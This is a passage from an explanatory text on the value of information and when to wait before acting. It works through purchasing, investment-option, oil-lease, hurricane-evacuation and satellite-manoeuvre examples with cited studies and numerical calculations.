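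Once the agent has placed an order it cannot cancel, news about demand has no value for that decision, though it may still help the agent decide what to do with the stock. Before committing, the agent has to consider what the news might be, even if it cannot get the news in time. Suppose the supplier also offers a mixed batch that gains 20 if demand is high and loses 5 if it is low. Its expected gain is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10, so it is a better purchase than the original batch. An agent that first guessed the demand and then chose the best action for its guess would never buy the mixed batch, because the original batch is better if demand is high and buying nothing is better if demand is low.

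Lin and colleagues give a similar example about what an agent should save. A future question will concern one of eight independent yes-or-no facts, and the agent will not be able to consult the original records again. If it must write its notes before it sees the question, it has to keep all eight facts to be certain of answering correctly, but it needs only one if it sees the question first.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

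The calculation is only as reliable as its probabilities, and an overconfident agent will undervalue information. Suppose the agent puts the probability of high demand at 0.9 when it should be 0.6. Even after an unfavourable result from the 80% trial, it would still put high demand at 0.69 and buy, so it would treat the trial as worthless when it is actually worth 8. An agent that overrates the trial's accuracy makes the opposite mistake and could pay up to 8 for a result that may be no better than that of the 60% trial, which is worth nothing.

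An agent can detect overconfidence by comparing its past estimates with what happened. For example, it may find that only six in ten of the events it rated at 0.9 took place. If it has enough comparable cases, it can replace its stated probabilities with the observed frequencies. Otherwise, it can repeat the calculation for a range of probabilities. The 80% trial is worth 12 if the probability of high demand is 0.5, 4 if it is 0.7, and nothing from 0.8 upwards. If the trial costs 3, the agent should run it at any probability between 0.5 and 0.7, so it doesn't need a more exact estimate within that range.

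Leaving an outcome off the list is harder to detect. Heckerman and colleagues assume that the agent's hypotheses cover every possibility, as is usual in such calculations. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that a regulator bans the product and makes the batch worthless, and that high and low demand split the other 90% in the same ratio as before. The expected gain from buying is then 0.54 × 40 − 0.36 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 1.2, instead of 8. Finding out whether a ban is coming would be worth 6. An agent that left the ban off its list would value that information at zero, and more careful arithmetic would not correct the error.

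The usual sign that the agent's list of outcomes is incomplete is that something happens to which it had given no probability. The agent can partly fix this by adding an entry for "something else". It can base the entry's probability on how often past outcomes were missing from the list, and estimate the loss cautiously. It can then ask someone who knows the trade what other outcomes are possible.

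A third mistake is to value each observation as if the agent had to act immediately after it. Suppose the agent can run two independent trials, each of which is right 60% of the time and costs 0.50. One trial alone is worth nothing, as shown above, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will buy without testing. But if both results are unfavourable, which happens with probability 0.24, the probability of high demand drops to 0.4 and buying would lose 8 on average. The pair is therefore worth 0.24 × 8 = 1.92, nearly twice its total cost of 1.00. The agent can do slightly better by running the second trial only if the first result is unfavourable.

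An observation can be useless on its own but decisive when combined with another. In another example from Lin and colleagues, one of four archive entries contains the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the agent has time to open only one. A note giving the correct location doesn't reveal whether the answer is yes or no, but it reduces the chance of a wrong answer from 3/8 to zero because the agent knows which entry to open.

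This mistake is likely when no single test seems worth buying but perfect information would be worth far more than the tests cost. In the purchasing example, perfect information is worth 16 and the tests cost 0.50. Checking every sequence of tests soon becomes impractical, so Heckerman and colleagues proposed a shortcut. The agent ranks the tests by their individual value after costs, then calculates the value of the first two together, the first three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than it costs, the agent runs the first test and repeats the calculation with the result.

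The shortcut can miss a good combination further down the ranking, but looking one step ahead has no general guarantee either. It falls at most about 37% short of the best possible result when each new observation adds less than the one before. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that the value of information does not always follow that pattern, since an agent may need several observations before it has reason to change its action. In practice the error can be small. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which looking only one step ahead did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease.

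The last problem can occur with a single source if the agent buys too little from it. Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has no value at the margin. Whitmeyer (2024) explains in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* that if the agent clearly prefers one action, evidence that barely changes its probabilities will not change what it does. Chade and Schlee (2001) write in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* that the theorem implies agents will not buy small quantities of information, and that their demand will jump when the price falls far enough. The result can fail if the agent starts out indifferent between two actions, because then even weak evidence can decide between them.

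An agent can mistake this flat start for proof that research isn't worth its cost. Suppose a survey costs 1 for every five percentage points of accuracy above 50%. A survey that is right 60% of the time costs 2 and is worth nothing, while one that is right 80% of the time costs 6 and is worth 8. An agent that gives up after trying the cheap survey will miss the better one, so it should calculate the value of several sizes of survey before rejecting them all.

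The agent can also look for a different kind of source. Whitmeyer shows that even the first small amount of information has value if the agent can choose its most useful form. The 60% trial removes about 0.028 bits of uncertainty on average. A source that reveals demand with certainty just under 3% of the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, removes the same amount. The trial is worth nothing, but the other source is worth about 0.46 because the agent can avoid the purchase when it reveals low demand.

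## Deciding whether to wait

Sometimes the missing information will arrive on its own if the agent waits, so the agent loses only what it would have gained by acting sooner. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) gives the rule that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

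### The price of closing a choice

In 1974, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry treated losing the chance to learn first as a drawback of any irreversible act. On their account, clearing a forest is worthwhile only if earnings from the land at least cover the forest's expected value plus the value of being able to decide later.

In the OECD chapter's example, keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. At even odds, committing never to clear the forest is worth 190 on average. But an owner who waits to find out can keep a valuable forest and clear a poor one, for an average of (320 + 140)/2 = 230. Clearing the forest today should therefore have to be worth more than 230, although a conventional study would approve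 it at anything above 190. The owner in this example only wants the best average result, so the extra 40 is not due to risk aversion.

### How much delay an agent can afford

The purchasing agent can use the same reasoning. It can buy a batch for 60 that will be worth 100 if demand is high, which has probability 0.6, and 20 otherwise. Buying now has an expected gain of 8. Suppose the agent can wait a month to learn the demand and still buy at 60. It will then buy only if demand is high, for an expected gain of 24.

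The supplier may charge more next month. At a later price P, waiting is better if

0.6 × (100 − P) > 8,

which holds as long as P is below about 86.7. The agent can accept a price increase of more than 40% in return for knowing what it is buying. Alternatively, the price may stay at 60 but another customer may take the batch. Waiting is then better if the chance of losing the offer is below two thirds, since 24 × 1/3 = 8. The two risks can also occur together. With a later price of 70 and an even chance of losing the offer, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 9, which is only just better than buying now.

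These limits are high because the news is always right and the purchase is barely worth making without it. If next month's news is right 80% of the time, the agent should wait only if the later price is below about 74 or, at an unchanged price, if the chance of losing the offer is below one half. If the news is always right but the agent already gives high demand a probability of 0.8, the limits are a price of 70 and a one-quarter chance of losing the offer.

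### Only bad news makes waiting worthwhile

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net value of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386, even though the firm misses the first year's sale.

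The $86 advantage of waiting depends on how far the price might fall, but not on how far it might rise. If the higher price were $200 instead of $150, building now would be worth $550 and waiting $636, so the advantage would still be $86. If the lower price were $20 instead of $50, the advantage would grow to $236. If the price could fall no further than $75, the firm would want the factory in either case and should build it now.

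Under Bernanke's bad-news principle (1983), waiting helps only when the news is bad enough that committing earlier would have been a mistake. When the news is good, an agent that waited does what it would have done anyway, only later. Maoz (2005), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, shows that the level of profit at which a firm should invest can stay the same when only the most profitable outcomes change.

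An agent should therefore wait for news only if it could learn something that would make it regret acting now. The size of the good outcome still matters when the agent could lose the whole opportunity by waiting. If the batch were worth 200 in high demand instead of 100, waiting would still avoid an expected loss of 16, but the agent would have more to lose if another customer bought the batch first. The highest acceptable chance of losing the offer would fall from about 67% to about 19%.

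### Two measures of option value

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which can lead to mistakes. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how they are related, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) works out the exact relationship.

Quasi-option value, a measure from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning for an agent that has already decided to wait. It is how much more waiting is worth with news than without it. Real option value, which Dixit and Pindyck popularized, is how much more the best plan is worth when the agent may wait than when it must act now or never. The table shows both calculations for the purchasing agent, which would gain 8 by buying now.

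| | Price stays at 60 | Price rises to 70 | Price rises to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from waiting, with news | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Expected gain from waiting, without news | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Quasi-option value | 16 | 18 | 6 |
| Real option value | 16 | 10 | 0 |
| Better choice | Wait | Wait | Buy now |

If the price will rise to 90, the quasi-option value is 6, but the agent should still buy now because its expected gain from doing so is 8. An agent that waited whenever the quasi-option value was positive would wait too often. The agent should add the quasi-option value to what it could gain by postponing without any news, which Traeger calls the simple option value, and wait only if the total exceeds the expected gain from acting now.

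Real option value gives a more direct answer, since the agent should wait whenever this value is above zero. At zero, the agent gains nothing by waiting, so it should buy if the expected gain from buying is positive and otherwise drop the idea. Traeger recommends using real option value to make the decision and the quasi-option and simple option values to explain it, because those two show separately what the agent gains from learning and from mere postponement.

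### When a project must be worth twice its cost

The purchasing agent is waiting for one piece of news, but the value of a mine or factory changes daily and never settles, so its owner needs a rule for when to stop waiting. McDonald and Siegel derived one in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), and Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book made it widely known.

Let V be what the finished project would be worth today, and I the cost of building it, which the agent cannot recover. V changes randomly, and its volatility σ is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The interest rate is r. The payout rate δ is the part of the project's yearly return, as a share of V, that the agent receives only after investing, such as rent from a building.

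Suppose the agent decides to invest as soon as V reaches some level C, and so to gain C − I at that moment. A higher C means a larger gain but a longer wait. McDonald and Siegel show that a payment of 1 at the moment V first reaches C is worth (V/C)^β today, where β is a number above 1 that depends on r, δ and σ. The plan is therefore worth

(C − I) × (V/C)^β.

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives C = β(C − I). The best threshold, V*, is then

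V* = I × β/(β − 1),

with

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20%, then r − δ is zero, 2r/σ² is 2, and β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2, so the threshold is twice the cost. Investing now in a project that costs 100 and is worth 100 today gains nothing. A plan to invest when V reaches 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)² = 22.2. Waiting for 200 is worth 25, but waiting for 300 is worth only 22.2 because the larger gain comes too late.

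The next table shows how the threshold changes with volatility and the payout rate, at an interest rate of 4%.

| Payout rate δ | Volatility σ | β | Value required, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 |
| 4% | 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4% | 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 |
| 8% | 20% | 3.56 | 1.39 |

McDonald and Siegel found that waiting until a project is worth twice its cost can be optimal under parameter values they called "surprisingly reasonable", and Pindyck considers a volatility of 20% or 30% conservative for many projects. If such values are realistic, the usual business-school rule of investing as soon as a project is worth more than it costs is badly wrong. Greater uncertainty also makes an opportunity more valuable to hold but its owner slower to use it. When the oil price fell and became harder to predict in the mid-1980s, oil companies paid more than ever for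 land with oil under it but spent less on developing it. Pindyck thinks this effect of uncertainty helps explain why.

An agent should not use a factor of two as a general safety margin. The formula assumes that the opportunity lasts forever, nobody else can take it, none of the cost is recoverable, and the value follows a particular kind of random path. It also requires an estimate of volatility, and the table shows that a threshold based on 20% would be far too low if volatility were actually 30%. For a one-off choice, if the agent knows when the news will arrive, the simpler comparison in the purchasing example is more suitable.

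### What shortens the wait

An expiry date lowers the threshold for investing. In McDonald and Siegel's model, an agent that still holds the opportunity on its last day should invest if the project is worth more than it costs, because it can't invest later. If an offer expires before the news arrives, the agent gains nothing by waiting for that news and has to accept or decline based on what it already knows.

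The opportunity may also disappear without warning, for instance if a competitor releases a better product. McDonald and Siegel find that a constant risk of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. With the project's expected growth held at zero, as in the example above, a risk of 10% a year lowers the threshold from twice the cost to about 1.46 times the cost.

Competition for the same opportunity can make every agent act too early, even when none has misjudged demand or the value of the news. Suppose several identical agents want the one batch, and the supplier picks a buyer at random if more than one orders at the same time. If two agents both wait for the news, each has an expected gain of 24/2 = 12, compared with 8 for buying alone today. They may both wait if each trusts the other to do so. With four agents, waiting together is worth only 6 each, so any one of them would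 do better to buy now. All four then order now, and their combined expected gain drops from 24 to 8.

Competitors can also be a reason to wait, since one firm's result may inform the others. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* looks for this effect in later gas wells on land that companies already hold. A company drilling such a well gains little by going first, and its decision affects the value of its neighbours' projects only through the information it reveals. An agent that sees its rivals waiting therefore needs to know whether they could take the opportunity from it or only learn from its result.

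Waiting can also cost money directly. With perfect news and an unchanged price, waiting is worth 16 more than buying now, before subtracting any losses from being out of stock. If the purchasing agent loses 2 for each day without stock, waiting is worthwhile for up to eight days. The payout rate has the same role in the investment formula. Doubling it from 4% to 8% lowers the threshold for investing from twice the cost to 1.39 times the cost.

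Some of the losses from waiting are permanent too. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but the warming that happens without those cuts can't be undone either. The prospect of better science may be a reason to delay the spending, but the damage grows in the meantime. An official who waits for a better storm forecast takes a similar risk, because the roads may be impassable by the time it arrives. In such cases, doing nothing is also a commitment, and the agent has to account for the harm it could cause.

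### Whether irreversibility always favours caution

Some commitments create choices instead of closing them, so Arrow and Fisher's argument does not generalize to a rule that an agent expecting better information should always commit less today.

Suppose the purchasing agent cannot buy the batch today, and can order next month, after it has learned the demand, only if it pays a non-refundable registration fee of 10 today. If no news were coming, the agent would expect to gain 8 from next month's purchase, so it would refuse to pay 10 for the right to make it. With perfect news on the way, that right is worth 24, so the agent should pay. In this case, the prospect of better information increases irreversible spending.

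In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave conditions for whether an agent that expects better information should commit less now or more. They depend on the marginal value of the early commitment, which is how much a little more of it would add if the agent then makes the best later decision it can. This value varies with the probabilities the agent will hold once the news arrives. The agent should commit less now if the graph of this value against those probabilities is concave (bends downward), and more if it is convex (bends upward). If the graph is neither, better information could either raise or lower the best early commitment.

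Both examples fit. Let p be the probability of high demand after the news. A batch bought at 60 then has an expected gain of 80p − 40. If p is at least 0.5, the agent would buy next month anyway, so buying today makes no difference. If p is lower, buying today loses 40 − 80p. Graphed against p, the effect of buying early rises to zero at p = 0.5 and then stays flat, so it is concave. Without news, p stays at 0.6 and buying early costs nothing. With perfect news, p becomes 1 or 0, and buying early costs 16 on average. Registration is worth 80p − 50 if p is at least 0.5 and −10 if it is lower, so its graph is convex. Its average value rises from −2 without news to 14 with perfect news.

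Many real commitments can be of any size. Compared with an all-or-nothing choice, this makes it harder to predict whether the prospect of learning more should increase or reduce the commitment. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, finds that some conclusions about irreversible development need modifying when a developer can choose how much to build. In climate policy, the possibility of learning more is a reason both to spend less on emission-cutting equipment that may prove unnecessary and to emit less of a gas that is hard to remove.

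Another objection is that the value of waiting may be small compared with other errors in the calculation. The OECD chapter cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but that this effect mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up the chance to learn more first was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The evidence is too limited to support a standard allowance for option value, so an agent has to calculate it case by case.

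### How oil companies time their wells

Oil and gas drilling is a good test of the theory because companies choose when to drill, cannot recover the cost of a well, and sell at a price that changes daily. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (Kellogg, 2014) compared drilling in Texas with the expected volatility of the oil price. Companies drilled less when they expected more volatility, by an amount consistent with the theoretical optimum. Ignoring changes in volatility would have cost them a significant amount. Volatility implied by the prices of options on oil futures, which reflects traders' expectations, explained the companies' behaviour better than measures based on past prices. *Uncertainty and investment* (Dossani and Elder, 2024) found an effect in the same direction in weekly counts of US drilling rigs since 2012.

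A deadline can outweigh the benefit of waiting. Under a typical US lease, a company must drill a producing well within a few years or lose the lease. One well usually keeps the lease, and the right to drill more, for as long as production continues. Herrnstadt, Kellogg and Lewis (2024), in *Drilling Deadlines and Oil and Gas Development*, studied 1,226 plots of about a square mile each in Louisiana's Haynesville Shale, where 92% of leases gave the company three years. Drilling rose sharply just before the first lease on a plot ran out, and again two years later, when the extensions that many leases allowed ended.

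The rush reduced profits. Herrnstadt and colleagues estimated what companies earned from the first well on each of 73 plots. Wells drilled when no leases were about to expire earned an average of $1.18 million. When leases on more than 10% of a plot were about to expire, the average was $0.24 million and 37% of the wells lost money. These figures come from a statistical model of costs and output, not company accounts, but they fit the pattern of drilling. Of the 712 plots with any Haynesville wells, 74% had only one, which suggests many companies drilled to keep the land and then stopped.

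Drilling a well that loses money can make sense if, like paying the registration fee, it gives the company the right to decide later, in this case whether to drill more wells if the gas price recovers. The company should accept the loss only if that right is worth more than the loss.

Landowners may still have reason to keep the deadlines. They also take a royalty, a share of revenue, which makes drilling less attractive to the company and so delays it. Herrnstadt and colleagues simulated an average plot under four kinds of lease. The last column gives the combined gain to company and landowner after tax.

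| Lease | Chance of a well within 5 years | Combined gain, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| No royalty, no deadline | 30% | 2.60 |
| No royalty, 5-year deadline | 90% | 2.14 |
| 25% royalty, no deadline | 8% | 1.71 |
| 25% royalty, 5-year deadline | 25% | 1.76 |

Without a royalty, the deadline makes companies drill too soon and wastes $0.46 million. With a 25% royalty, companies would otherwise drill too late, so the deadline helps slightly. Across plots of all qualities, it recovers 7.3% of the value lost to the royalty. The gain is small partly because the deadline speeds up only the first well, and partly because the royalty also leads companies to use less water to fracture the rock, which lowers output. In a simulation with room for only one well and no effect of water on output, the deadline recovers 42.6%.

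### When the adviser prefers early or late action

In practice, the person who runs the tests often cares when the decision-maker acts, unlike the sources of news considered so far. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models an adviser who chooses which tests to run and when. The adviser cannot hide or falsify a result, but can avoid learning something by not testing for it.

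An adviser who wants to prevent action can make it much less likely by choosing what to test. Suppose the purchasing agent has to decide today and would buy, since it puts the probability of high demand at 0.6. The adviser designs a test that confirms high demand one time in three when demand is high, and is otherwise inconclusive. The test therefore confirms high demand with probability 0.2. After an inconclusive result, the probability of high demand is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, at which the agent is indifferent and, in the model, doesn't buy. The adviser has reduced the chance of a purchase from 100% to 20% with an honest test. The agent's expected gain is 0.2 × 40 = 8, the same as with no test. A test that always revealed demand would have raised it to 24.

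When a decision can be put off repeatedly, an adviser who strongly prefers delay gives out information in small amounts. The adviser stays quiet while the decision-maker is content to wait, and runs a partial test only when the decision-maker is about to act. The adviser would do better by promising to reveal everything on a later date, because this would give the decision-maker a reason to wait. But the decision-maker can foresee that the adviser would no longer want to do so once that date came. The decision-maker can believe the promise, and benefit from the adviser's information, only if the two largely agree on when to act.

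An adviser who wants the decision-maker to act early ends up revealing everything at once. The decision-maker expects the adviser to release any information that might speed up the decision, and so waits for it. Holding back then only prolongs the delay. The adviser can be worse off than if there had been nothing to reveal, because the decision-maker might have acted sooner without the prospect of news.

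Orlov and colleagues apply the model to drug recalls, where the company usually wants the regulator to wait longer than the regulator would like. They predict that the company will begin with imprecise trials that are unlikely to uncover harm. If bad news from patients builds up, the company will eventually run an informative trial, and it will withdraw the drug itself if the trial confirms the problem. They cite only anecdotal evidence for this. They also predict that trials run by an outside research organisation will be more informative on average but later, because outsourcing lets the company commit to testing it might otherwise cancel. A regulator offered such a trial still has to decide whether the result will be worth the harm patients may suffer before it arrives.

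## Timing an emergency decision while forecasts improve

An official watching a hurricane approach gets a new forecast every six hours. Each forecast tends to be more accurate than the last, but waiting for it leaves less time to evacuate the coast. The official must repeatedly choose between ordering an evacuation and waiting, and whether to wait today depends on what they would do with tomorrow's forecast. The standard method for such sequences of decisions is backward induction, which solves the last decision first, uses the answer to solve the one before it, and so on back to the present.

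### A storm two days away

Suppose evacuating a county today costs 10, a strike costs 50 if people are still there, and the probability of a strike is 0.3. The cost-loss rule favours evacuating now, because doing nothing has an expected loss of 15.

The cost-loss rule compares acting now with never acting, and leaves out acting tomorrow. Suppose the storm may turn out to sea by tomorrow, so the probability of a strike will then be either 0 or 0.6, with equal chances. Evacuating tomorrow costs 14, because the county has to hire more buses and crews at short notice. Backward induction starts with tomorrow's decision. If the probability is 0.6, staying put has an expected loss of 30, so the official would pay 14 to evacuate. If it is 0, they would do nothing. Waiting therefore costs 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 0 = 7 on average, less than the 10 it costs to evacuate today. The official should evacuate today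 only if it costs less than 7, whereas the cost-loss rule would allow anything up to 15.

Whether to wait depends on how fast the cost of evacuating rises. If evacuating tomorrow costs C, waiting costs C/2 on average, so the official should evacuate now if C is above 20. Evacuation may also become impossible overnight, for instance because a bridge floods. With a 0.6 probability of disaster, the county would then face an expected loss of 30 instead of an evacuation cost of 14. If tomorrow's cost is 14, waiting is still better as long as the chance that evacuation becomes impossible is below 3/8.

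Whether to wait also depends on how much uncertainty the next forecast can resolve. Suppose the probability tomorrow will be either 0.4 or 0.2, which still averages 0.3. The official would evacuate at 0.4, with a loss of 14, and stay put at 0.2, with an expected loss of 10. The expected loss from waiting is then 12, so the official should evacuate today.

The same method works for a longer sequence of decisions. Suppose the county in the first storm could delay until a third day, when evacuating would cost 25. If the probability were 0.6 tomorrow, it would be equally likely to rise to 0.9 or fall to 0.3 by the third day. The official would then pay 25 to evacuate at 0.9 or accept an expected loss of 15 at 0.3, for an average of 20. Evacuating tomorrow would cost only 14, so the official would not wait beyond then, and the cost of waiting today is still 7.

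### Planning with a model of storm tracks

Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, used this method for two US ports, Norfolk in Virginia and Galveston in Texas. Their decision-maker chooses every six hours between preparing and waiting. Lederer (2008), in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*, describes the model, which divides the Atlantic into cells of one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude. Regnier and Harr used the tracks of 538 storms from 1950 to 2002 to count how often a storm in one cell moved to each of the others within six hours. In an area around the Caribbean where changes of direction most affect landfall, the model also includes the storm's heading.

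Let q(j, k) be the probability that a storm in state j will be in state k six hours later. C(j) is the cost of preparing when the storm is in state j. The expected cost of a storm under the best plan is then

V(j) = min { C(j), Σ q(j, k) V(k) }.

The first term is the cost of preparing now, and the second is the cost of waiting six hours and then choosing well. All costs are fractions of the loss from a strike on an unprepared target, so V is 1 if the storm arrives before anyone has prepared. Preparing costs 0.1 if there is enough time to do it properly, and the cost rises towards 1 as time runs out.

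Planning ahead saved up to 6% at Norfolk and up to 8% at Galveston compared with applying the cost-loss rule afresh at every forecast. The savings were largest for preparations that take 24 to 60 hours, because waiting 6 to 12 hours then often brings useful information. Some other preparation times showed no savings. In a simulation of 10,000 storms, planning ahead cut false alarms by about a quarter but slightly increased the number of late preparations and of strikes on unprepared targets.

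The average saving already includes the losses from those extra strikes, but only if the loss figure covers everything the official cares about, including deaths. The simulated storms followed the same probabilities the decision-maker used for planning, so an official who knows less about how real storms move would probably save less.

Regnier and Harr, in *Information Forecasting for Hurricane Preparation*, consider the full calculation unrealistic during most storms, because officials would have to quantify how the forecast might change and what each delay would cost. They suggest a simpler aid, an "information forecast", which shows how much the forecast's accuracy is likely to improve over the next few updates. In their example, a major hurricane is 36 hours away and the probability of hurricane-force winds is 30%. In Miami, the forecast is unlikely to improve much for at least 12 hours,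 so an official might reasonably evacuate at once. In Norfolk, it should improve a great deal within 6 to 12 hours, so an official might wait, and order a faster evacuation if the storm does not turn away.

Most hurricane evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary, even when officials time them well. In *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008), Regnier calculated the false alarm rate for officials who want at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes. With typical clearance times, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. Even at 76%, officials order about three unnecessary evacuations for each one that precedes a strike. Officials can choose well and still have this record, but it may make residents less willing to leave.

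Evacuating the coast faster can reduce false alarms by letting officials decide later. Regnier estimated that cutting the lead time from 72 to 48 hours for major population centres could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Regnier and Harr had earlier found, however, that shortening a preparation hardly reduces false alarms until it takes less than about 40 hours, and that the biggest gain for New Orleans would come from going from 24 hours to 18. The two results are hard to compare because one is in dollars and the other is a share of threatening storms. A small drop in the false-alarm rate could still save a large sum if each evacuation empties a big city.

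### Better forecasts, same roads

Both hurricane studies used models based only on the tracks of past storms. Even then, these models were less accurate than the official forecasts, which have since improved greatly. In the 2025 Atlantic season, the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts of a storm's position were wrong by an average of 60 km one day ahead, 99 km two days ahead and 158 km three days ahead (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*). These errors have fallen by roughly 75% over about two decades.

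The Center also compared its forecasts with those of a Google DeepMind AI model and a simple baseline that uses only past storms and the current storm's recent motion. The table gives the average position error in kilometres. It covers only the 2025 forecasts for which every method was available, so the official figures differ slightly from those for the whole season.

| Time ahead | Baseline | Official forecast | Google DeepMind |
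|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 164 | 58 | 49 |
| 2 days | 354 | 91 | 77 |
| 3 days | 544 | 151 | 123 |
| 4 days | 699 | 211 | 207 |
| 5 days | 794 | 312 | 321 |

The baseline is the closest of the three to the models in the hurricane studies. The 76% figure for false alarms would therefore probably be lower with today's forecasts. The 8% saving from planning ahead could be larger or smaller, depending on how much forecasts still improve during the hours when an official could wait, rather than on how good they are overall.

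Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, in tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, the AI model's three-day forecasts were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. An official who already follows the National Hurricane Center gains less, because its forecasters combine many models with their own judgment. In the 2025 comparison, the AI model's 48-hour forecasts were about as accurate as the official 36-hour forecasts, an advantage of about 12 hours. The gap has since widened at longer range. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that, for the season up to 6 September, the model's five-day track errors were up to 30% smaller than the official ones.

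When forecasts gain a day of accuracy, an official knows more at the deadline for ordering an evacuation, but the deadline stays the same. If a city takes 48 hours to clear, the official must still give the order at least 48 hours before dangerous winds arrive. In the storm example, suppose a better model lets the official learn today, instead of tomorrow, whether the probability is 0.6 or 0. The official then evacuates in half of all cases, at today's cost of 10, so the average cost is 5.

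A county that could have waited until tomorrow saves 2, because its average cost falls from 7 to 5. A county whose roads are so slow that it must decide today saves 5, because it would otherwise have paid 10 every time. Better forecasts are therefore worth most to the places that take longest to evacuate, which also have to decide when forecasts are least accurate. Between 2021 and 2025, a third of official Atlantic forecasts made three days ahead were off by more than about 176 km, compared with 72 km for those made one day ahead.

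Building roads or adding buses instead moves the deadline and leaves the forecast unchanged. Kim and Bickel model this kind of investment and point out that a faster evacuation lets officials wait longer and so act on better information. In the example, a county that becomes able to wait cuts its average cost from 10 to 7.

A good track forecast may not be enough for a decision, because officials also need to know how strong the storm will be. Official forecasts of wind speed two days ahead were 37% less accurate in 2025 than in the previous five years, largely because so many storms strengthened rapidly. AI models may help predict strength too. Google DeepMind's model helped the National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica in 2025. The model now produces 1,000 possible scenarios for each storm instead of 50, which should give better estimates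 of unlikely but very damaging outcomes.

How much a forecast jumps around also matters to someone who can act only once. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, the AI model had the smallest track errors overall, but Local 10 notes that its early forecasts swung back and forth much more than the official ones. If an official evacuates as soon as the probability crosses a threshold, each swing could trigger an unnecessary evacuation that can't be undone when the next forecast comes in. The Center's forecasters deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, so they may be slower to follow a real change in the storm's course.

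### Satellites that move out of the way

Satellite operators face a similar problem thousands of times a week. The US Space Force tracks objects in orbit and warns operators when two may collide, with updates about every eight hours. As the encounter nears, tracking improves and many of the threats disappear, but the manoeuvre needed to avoid the others gets larger.

To avoid a collision, a satellite usually speeds up or slows down slightly. This changes how long each orbit takes, so the satellite reaches the crossing point earlier or later, and the difference grows with every orbit. Suppose a satellite has to move 1 km from its original course. If it acts with 15 orbits left, or about a day, it must shift by 67 m per orbit. Acting 30 orbits ahead reduces the shift to 33 m per orbit and takes about half the propellant.

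An operator who waits from two days before the encounter until one day before therefore uses about twice as much propellant if the manoeuvre is still needed. Waiting saves propellant on average only if more than half of such threats disappear in the meantime. The storm example has the same break-even point, because waiting doubles the evacuation cost from 10 to 20, which cancels the benefit of a 50% chance that nobody will have to leave.

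*Markov Decision Processes for Satellite Maneuver Planning and Collision Avoidance* (Kuhl, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the problem as a choice between waiting and manoeuvring, made every eight hours starting 72 hours before the encounter. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state, as in the hurricane model. But a satellite's position and the uncertainty about it can take any value, so a computer cannot list every state and work backwards through them. The paper's program instead samples possible futures and chooses the action that does best on average.

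Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions*, trained a neural network by trial and error to decide when a satellite should move to avoid a collision. They compared it with a common practice of waiting until 24 hours before the encounter and then moving if the risk is still too high. They ran one test on simulated encounters and another on past warnings published by the European Space Agency.

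| Encounters | Policy | Propellant per manoeuvre | Total propellant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Trained network | 2.2 g | 0.7 kg |
| Simulated | Wait until 24 hours before | 4.7 g | 1.1 kg |
| Historical | Trained network | 3.1 g | 0.7 kg |
| Historical | Wait until 24 hours before | 4.7 g | 0.6 kg |

The network used less propellant per manoeuvre in both tests, but more in total on the historical encounters. Dividing the totals by the averages suggests that it made roughly 230 manoeuvres there, compared with about 130 for the policy of waiting. Each one used about a third less propellant, but the extra 100 manoeuvres outweighed that saving. In the simulated encounters, the saving per manoeuvre was larger and there were fewer extra manoeuvres, so moving early used less propellant overall.

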